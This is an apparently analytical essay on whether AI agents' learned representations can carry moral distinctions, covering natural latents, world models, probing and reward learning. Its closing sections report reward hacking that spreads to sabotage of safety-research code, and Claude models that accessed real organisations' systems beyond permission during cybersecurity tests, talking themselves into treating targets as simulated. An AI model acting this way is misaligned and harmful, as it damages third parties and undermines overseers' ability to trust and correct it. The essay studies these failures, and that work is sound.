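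The conditions don't have to hold exactly. In a worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias can name the more common side in the first batch with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

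### Do moral categories meet the conditions?

Wentworth and Lorell's examples of natural latents are temperature, the bias of a die or coin, and quantities that a system conserves over time. They don't discuss moral categories, and they point out that natural latents don't always exist.

Some morally important facts are probably close to being natural latents. A death usually leaves a trace in a hospital's records and another in the family's messages, and either is enough to establish that it happened. These traces also share other information, such as the person's name, so the death doesn't explain everything they have in common and isn't a natural latent for this pair. But Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's whenever Alice's satisfies redundancy and Bob's satisfies mediation. So a model that fully explains the connection between the records and the messages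 must contain the information that someone died.

Redundancy is less likely for facts that leave few traces. If a ventilator stops briefly while its user is alone, and the machine keeps no log, the only evidence may be the user's memory. Consent is hard to detect because a signed form can look the same whether the person agreed freely or under pressure. Other pairs of observations may reveal these facts, but someone has to find them. Suffering will often be hardest to translate when people are isolated or, like Sen's cheerful labourer Rogini, don't complain.

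Another problem is that two residents can agree on every fact about a power cut and still disagree about whether it was fair. An AI might be able to translate each resident's concept of fairness perfectly, but the theorem does not establish which concept the AI should use.

Even a successful translation leaves the voltage case unresolved. The company can still work out whether a district is "supplied" in the old sense, so the old objective still applies and gives both voltages 10. The theorem guarantees that an old concept carries over to the new model, but the company must decide how to value a distinction that was absent from the old concept. Wentworth and Lorell also note that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

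### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, studies the move from one imperfect model to the next. He calls it "model splintering" when concepts that worked in the old model stop working in the new one. A reward function splinters if several natural ways of extending it to the new model give different results.

In the company's past records, for instance, supplied districts always had full voltage, working lights and few complaints. Any of these could define "supplied" in new cases. If the company learns only that some meters are grey and others white, the three definitions still agree and nothing splinters. But they disagree about a district where the lights are on and the voltage is too low for a ventilator. A program that checked for such disagreements could stop and ask an engineer, which is an advantage over de Blanc's method, which always produces an answer.

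The check depends on which extensions count as "natural". Some extension always disagrees with the others, such as one that ignores low voltage on Tuesdays, so a program that considered every extension would never stop asking questions. To exclude the unnatural ones, someone has to judge which differences are worth caring about, as in Broome's test for when two outcomes count as different.

If there is no time to ask, the program could be cautious and give each state the lowest score it gets under any natural extension. If the extensions score full and low voltage at (10, 10) and (11, 1), the program uses 10 for full voltage and 1 for low voltage. In the shortage, cutting A scores 10 and running both districts at low voltage scores 2, so the company cuts A. This protects a ventilator user in B. But a user in A loses their ventilator either way, and if there is no user in B, A's residents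 lose all their power for little benefit.

Asking people what they value works only if they have an answer. Armstrong's slides, *"Generalised" models*, give the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were strong but underdefined. Such a person could hold these loyalties together while Yugoslavia existed. When it broke up in the 1990s, they had to choose between them, and their earlier values may not have settled which to keep. Similarly, most engineers would say at once that a stopped ventilator matters, but they may have no view on how many homes with dim lights are as bad as one home with no lights. If an AI asks them, they may make up an answer on the spot.

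## Do agents that learn their own representations raise the same issue?

Engineers who split "supplied" into full and low voltage know which states their model contains, but nobody lists the states of a modern neural network. The network turns camera images, sensor readings or text into long rows of numbers, called activations, and training adjusts how it does this. If two situations produce the same activations, the agent treats them as one state, whatever its objective.

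What designers train the network to predict mostly determines which situations produce different activations. Most agents learn to predict reward, the next observation or the next word of human writing, and each of these targets leaves out different distinctions between situations.

### Predicting reward

AlphaZero had the rules of chess from the start. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues describe its successor, MuZero, which learns its own model of each game. MuZero converts the board or screen into a hidden state, then computes a new hidden state for each action it considers. From every hidden state it predicts the immediate reward, the value and the policy (here, the moves that a search would favour). Training minimises the errors in these predictions, summed over the current step and several imagined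 ones:

loss = Σₖ (reward errorₖ + value errorₖ + policy errorₖ)

A further small penalty discourages large weights in the network. The loss does not require the hidden state to resemble the board or to contain enough information to reconstruct it. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such a model can work. An agent that plans by estimating values uses its model to calculate updates of the form

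T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)],

where v gives each state a value and E is the average over the actions that policy π might take and the states that might follow. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same updates for every policy and every function v that the designer has chosen to consider.

Suppose a power cut leads to one of two states, "user safe" or "user harmed". If every function v gives these states the same value, a model with a zero probability of harm is equivalent to one with the correct probability, 50%. If the designer adds a function that values them differently, only a model with the correct probability is equivalent to the true one. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as designers add policies and functions, until only the true model is left. In a problem with 100 states and two actions, the transition probabilities have 19,800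 degrees of freedom. Requiring correct updates for every policy and 50 independent functions leaves at most 10,000, and using 100 independent functions leaves none.

A stricter condition is bisimulation, the φ_model rule that merged states must share their rewards and transition probabilities. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, work with a distance instead of this yes-or-no test:

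d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ [(1 − c) · |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c · W]

W measures how far apart the next states are likely to be, using the same distance d, and c is a number between 0 and 1. In the power cut, today's choice doesn't affect where the ventilator user will be next, so W is zero and the distance between "user in A" and "user in B" is (1 − c)h. With c = 0.9, this distance is 1 if the penalty h is 10, and zero if the reward ignores the user.

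Zhang and colleagues trained networks to place situations at roughly these distances, and tested one in a driving simulator. The reward rose with progress along a highway and fell with steering and the force of collisions. The car travelled 179 metres on average, compared with 123 and 107 for two rival methods. The network had learned to ignore clouds and the position of the sun. It also grouped obstacles together, and they comment that whether an obstacle is a dark wall, a bright car or a truck is irrelevant to the task. That is true for this reward, but the difference matters on a real road because a car, unlike a wall, usually has people in it.

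A designer who later added a penalty for injuring other drivers might find that the network no longer separated cars from walls. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about a robot that learns to walk. The robot's representation will probably also work for running, but not for picking up objects, because objects didn't affect the walking reward, so the network will have ignored them.

The limit claim therefore still holds, and it applies most strongly to objectives introduced after training. The constitution claim gets little support, because the reward determines which distinctions the network needs, much as it does for Aronowitz's maze walker.

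Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence for the influence claim in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*. They trained the same architecture in two ways, with the same task rewards. One version learned to predict rewards and its own next state, and the other learned to reconstruct the camera images. On six simulated tasks with distracting video backgrounds, the first averaged 701 points and the second 417, although the second did slightly better at walking.

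Freed and colleagues also point out that their objective determines what the network has to keep, but not what it has to discard, so a network that remembered everything would also satisfy it. The network loses information because its capacity is limited, so it could keep a fact about the ventilator user by chance even if no reward depended on that fact.

### Predicting the next observation

An agent can also learn about the world without using reward. Dreamer, a series of agents that began in 2019, learns a world model that predicts its observations, then practises inside that model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Its performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and less on predicting reward.

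Dreamer therefore keeps many details that its task doesn't need. Freed and colleagues showed this with a simulated robot arm that had to lift a cube in front of one of 88 indoor scenes. For each camera frame, they searched the other attempts for the five frames with the most similar representations. The background matched the original's in 41% of these frames for Dreamer and 8% for the reward-driven model. For a network that ignored the background, the figure would be about 1%. The two agents performed about equally well, but Dreamer had three times as many parameters.

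Those extra details could help people whom the reward leaves out. If a control-room screen shows where ventilator users live, a network that learns to predict the screen may encode their location because doing so improves its predictions. A penalty added later could then use that information.

However, this kind of training favours whatever takes up most of the image. *Dreaming* (2020) calls the result "object vanishing". Suppose a ventilator's warning light covers four pixels of a 64 × 64 image, with brightness from 0 to 1. Missing the light completely adds 4 × 1² = 4 to the squared error, while an error of 0.05 in each of the other 4,092 pixels adds about 10. Correcting the barely visible error in the background therefore reduces the total more than learning to reproduce the light. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) similarly reports that Dreamer sometimes fails to perceive crucial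 elements when there are visual distractions.

Attempts to fix this give designers new choices. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) uses masks from another vision model to mark the parts of an image that matter, and warns that the agent may lose any relevant object the mask misses. In *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), Hauri and Zenke have the network predict its own next representation instead of pixels, and match Dreamer's performance in the survival game Crafter. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gets most of its knowledge from unlabelled video, so whoever selects the video influences what the agent can tell apart.

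Here the reward doesn't come before the distinctions, so one of Aronowitz's reasons for treating them as mere reflections of reward no longer applies. But it would be strange to say that Dreamer values wallpaper just because it encodes wallpaper. It learned to encode wallpaper by reducing pixel error, which didn't require anyone to care about wallpaper. The limit claim still holds, but the limits now depend on what the sensors pick up, how large it appears and how predictable it is.

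### Predicting human text

Language models first learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Learning the distinctions that writers make helps them do this. People write about ventilators and power cuts, so a language model can connect the two without an engineer adding a field to a database.

Learned representations also pick up associations that nobody would choose to add. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan studied word vectors, a simpler technology that represents each word by the words that appear near it. The more strongly an occupation's vector was associated with women, the larger the share of its workers who were women, with a correlation of 0.90. The vectors for European American names were also closer to those for pleasant words than the vectors for African American names were.

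A language model that runs the power cut may know in general that some people depend on ventilators but not that one of them lives in district B. If its only tools are "cut A" and "cut B", it also can't pay the factory, even if it thinks of doing so. Missing actions can matter a great deal, as ImpossibleBench showed when it gave coding agents a way to flag a flawed task. Designers also write the prompt, and "keep costs down" directs the same model towards different facts than "get everyone through tonight safely" does.

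For language models, the limit claim is weaker for general concepts but still holds for particular facts and for actions. The constitution claim is more plausible for them than for the other agents, because writers drew many of the distinctions these models learn out of concern for people. Words such as "cruel" and "negligent" already contain a judgment. But a model that predicts text must distinguish cruelty from kindness to continue a villain's speech as well as a nurse's, so learning the distinction doesn't determine which of the two it will favour when it acts.

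### Do capable models end up with the same distinctions?

If all good models learned the same representation, how designers trained them would matter less. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical representation of reality, even if their architectures differ or some learn from images and others from text.

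They measured this by comparing each item's nearest neighbours in two models. For example, if three of the ten items most similar to "ventilator" in one model are also among the ten most similar in the other, the overlap for that item is 0.3. The average overlap between vision and language models increased with capability, but reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1.

Some of the other evidence has since weakened. Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), found that common similarity scores tend to be higher for wider networks, and for deeper ones because researchers can pick the best match among more pairs of layers. They corrected for this by comparing the scores with those for shuffled data. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend in measures of overall structure then largely disappeared,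 but the trend in neighbour overlap remained. This means that models' representations are becoming more similar in which items they place close together, but not in how close those items are.

Researchers still disagree about what to conclude. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction can remove the trend in overall similarity, so they consider global convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that only neighbour overlap has been linked to performance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that models share spurious correlations rather than an understanding of the same reality.

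*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones, so much of the similarity must come from their shared architecture. The trained models resembled one another mainly in how they processed their inputs, and most of all on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

Even if models' representations converged completely, their aims could still differ, as the utility's and the saboteur's do despite having the same states. Models trained on similar text may also share omissions, which their agreement would make harder to notice. Neighbour overlap doesn't test the conditions for natural latents, so it can't guarantee that a particular moral concept carries over from one model to another.

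### Robots that lack a feature

Some agents learn their objective from people. A robot might watch someone do a task, or feel them push its arm, and infer a reward of the form

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …,

where each feature φ measures something about the state and each weight w says how much it matters. If the robot lacks a feature that the person cares about, it will try to explain the person's behaviour with the ones it has.

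The roboticist Andreea Bobu and colleagues give an example in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). A robot carrying a coffee mug represents only one feature, distance from the table. When a person pushes the arm to keep the mug upright, the robot treats the push as information about distance, learns a preference the person doesn't have, and starts to move back and forth.

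In their solution, the robot estimates how well its features explain what people do. It assumes that the probability of a person choosing behaviour τ is proportional to exp(β · R(τ)), where R(τ) is the reward for τ. When β is high, the person nearly always chooses the behaviour with the highest reward, and when β is zero, the reward has no effect on their choice.

A program that observes an engineer handling the power cut could use the same method. Suppose its model includes only the costs of 10 and 12, while the engineer always spares the ventilator user. Over ten shortages, the user is in each district five times, so the engineer cuts A five times and B five times. With β = 1, the program would predict B only 12% of the time. The engineer's choices are about 77 times more likely with β = 0 than with β = 1, so the program should infer that cost doesn't explain them.

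In the mug example, a low estimate of β makes the robot learn less from the push. This limits the damage but doesn't teach the robot about spilled coffee. An earlier paper, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), says that robots should ideally identify the missing feature as well. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot does this by switching to a separate learning mode when β falls below a threshold. The person then guides the arm from positions where the feature is strong to positions where it is weak, such as from a tilted mug to an upright one. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) tested this on a real robot arm, whose raw state included the positions of its joints and nearby objects and the orientation of its hand. The robot could learn from these whether a mug was upright, but it could not have learned whether the coffee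 was hot.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look instead at how much each feature varies between people's demonstrations. If people care about a feature and have shown this clearly, it should vary little. When a feature varies a lot, the robot says in plain language that it is unsure about it and asks for more demonstrations. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's rewards significantly better than asking random questions. A feature may also vary because nobody cares about it, so it makes sense for the robot to ask. But the robot can ask only about features it already has. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which studies how to ask such questions, assumes a list of candidate features that may come from designers, learning or a language model.

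These methods can detect a gap only if someone's behaviour reveals it. If the engineer has never thought about ventilators and always cuts A, cost explains every choice, so the program will assign a high probability to its representation being complete.

### Learning values through shared concepts

An observer can also misread people's values by assuming that they see a situation as the observer does. Hamza loves birds but sorts windows by the number of panes, so he may buy windows with a coating that birds can't see. A program that assumes he compared coatings will infer that he doesn't care about birds. If it allows that he may never have thought about coatings, his purchase is compatible with caring about birds a great deal.

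In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues analyse this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. They show that ignoring differences in concepts can cause systematic errors about values, and propose inferring a person's concepts and values together. In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane and colleagues argue more broadly that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can align their values. That order may be too strict, since the robot with the mug learns about a new concept when someone tries to protect what they value.

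Andrea Wynn, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths tested whether human-like representations help. Their agents repeatedly chose between actions described in words and received rewards based on people's judgments of those actions. Agents learned more safely and generalised better when their sense of which actions were similar was closer to people's. This held for morality and for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. This makes sense because an agent that has learned not to pick pockets can avoid snatching purses without trying it first, if it treats the two as similar.

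People still provided the rewards in this experiment. Human-like similarities made their values easier to learn but didn't supply those values, and would probably also help an agent learn a con artist's standards.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can have the right reward and all the relevant information and still learn the wrong goal. In the standard example, published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal.

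In training, "get the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward, so nothing favoured the intended goal. Putting the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer. The designers' choice of training tasks determined which differences could affect what the agent learned, as a list of states does in a simpler model.

The same thing could happen to a utility whose reward includes a large penalty for harm. If the ventilator user lives in district B throughout training, always cutting power to A avoids both the harm and the higher cost, but only until the user moves.

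### Absent or unused?

An agent that ignores the user's location may lack information about it, or may have the information but not use it. Both cases produce the same behaviour but need different remedies, and researchers can often tell them apart by looking inside the network.

Researchers begin with a probe, a small model that tries to predict a fact from the network's activations. If the probe can predict which district the user is in, the activations contain that information. Researchers then edit the activations to indicate the other district and check whether the agent's choice changes.

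| The user's location is | Probe | Editing the activations | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Does no better than chance | Nothing to edit | Add a sensor, or retrain |
| Present but unused | Succeeds | Doesn't change the cut | Change the objective or the training tasks |
| Present and used | Succeeds | Changes the cut | If the user still loses power, check the weight on harm |

Probes can mislead whether they succeed or fail. A powerful probe may itself learn to infer a fact from scattered clues, so John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 that researchers check how well it can also learn random labels. A probe can also fail because it was trained to detect the wrong distinction.

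Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Simple linear probes of the network's activations were wrong more than 20% of the time about whether a square was black, white or empty, while more complex probes were wrong less than 2% of the time. When the researchers edited the board position in the activations, the network's predicted moves changed to match, so it was using this information. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simple probes also work well if they are trained to classify pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The network represented pieces by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was, a distinction Li's team hadn't thought to look for.

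### The same act, described as permitted

In language models, how an act is described during training can affect much more than that act. In October 2025, two groups of researchers published a technique called inoculation prompting. In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. If the training prompts also said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in capitals but in English. Because the prompt already called for Spanish, training did less to make it a general habit.

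In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic applied this to cheating. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. For example, when it worked on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When a single line in the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, this other misbehavior fell by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time in training.

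The rewards were the same in both versions, but the act counted as breaking a rule in only one of them, and this influenced how the model behaved elsewhere. That supports the influence claim, and perhaps a slightly stronger one. If training under one description produces a model that commits sabotage and training under another doesn't, the description has helped determine what the model later pursues.

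It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave a model misaligned only when certain triggers appear in the context, which ordinary tests don't reveal. A model that has learned to cheat when the prompt allows it might misbehave again when a user's prompt happens to resemble the one from training.

### Real or simulated?

In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July, attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and to the models' belief that their targets were simulated. In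 September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic revised this explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 recognised new evidence as a sign of real systems in only 1% of its steps, judging by its written reasoning. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to be real. So the model could tell a real system from a simulated one, but almost never did so during the task.

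To find out what drove the models' behaviour, the researchers edited the records of the incidents and let the models continue from there.

| Model | What the researchers added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | The share of runs that said so, or allowed for it, rose from 11% to 88%, but about 45% still went out of bounds, as before |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target was on the public internet | No run continued by the same route, but 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
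| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the setting was real | All runs backed off, compared with 14% after a neutral statement |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the setting was simulated | No run backed off |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the target was an established business | 67% still accessed it, compared with 69% before |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% still accessed it |

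The internal research model's fault seems to lie mostly in its belief, because its conduct followed whichever description appeared in its reasoning. This is also strong evidence for the influence claim. But the model had read the evidence in a way that let it carry on, and it conceded at least some bias every time it was questioned, so the belief wasn't an innocent mistake.

Opus 4.7 had no trouble distinguishing real targets from simulated ones. It said its target was a real company 89% of the time, but it also said it had permission 75% of the time. Its behaviour depended instead on the distinction between authorised and unauthorised access, and it hardly ever checked which applied.

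Mythos 5's behavior is the hardest to explain. Its aims look like the problem, since stronger evidence changed what it wrote but not what it did. But "this may be real" can mean a very small chance. When the researchers asked the model how likely it was that its target was real, it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less.

Suppose an agent gains b from continuing and counts harm to a real target as h. If there is a 5% chance that the target is real, the agent should stop when h is more than 20 times b. At 1%, it should stop only when h is more than 100 times b. Lowering the probability from 5% to 1% therefore has the same effect on its conduct as caring a fifth as much about the harm. If a model adjusts its beliefs to suit its task, we can't tell from its behaviour alone whether a fault is in its beliefs or its aims.

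Anthropic also examined the model's activations with a tool that describes them in plain language. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the tool described the activations as indicating something real. This suggests that the distinction between real and simulated was present but overridden. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions.

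The available actions also mattered. When the researchers gave the internal research model a way to end the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into someone else's system.

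Anthropic found no single cause in training. Many of its training environments are simulations, so the models may have learned to treat unclear situations as simulations too. But Mythos 5 used this excuse for misconduct in only about 0.025% of its training episodes, and less often as training went on.

The choice of training tasks did affect how biased the model's reasoning was. Some of Anthropic's tasks are impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts this and stops. Anthropic left a few early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with a wider range of these tasks averaged about 2.8.
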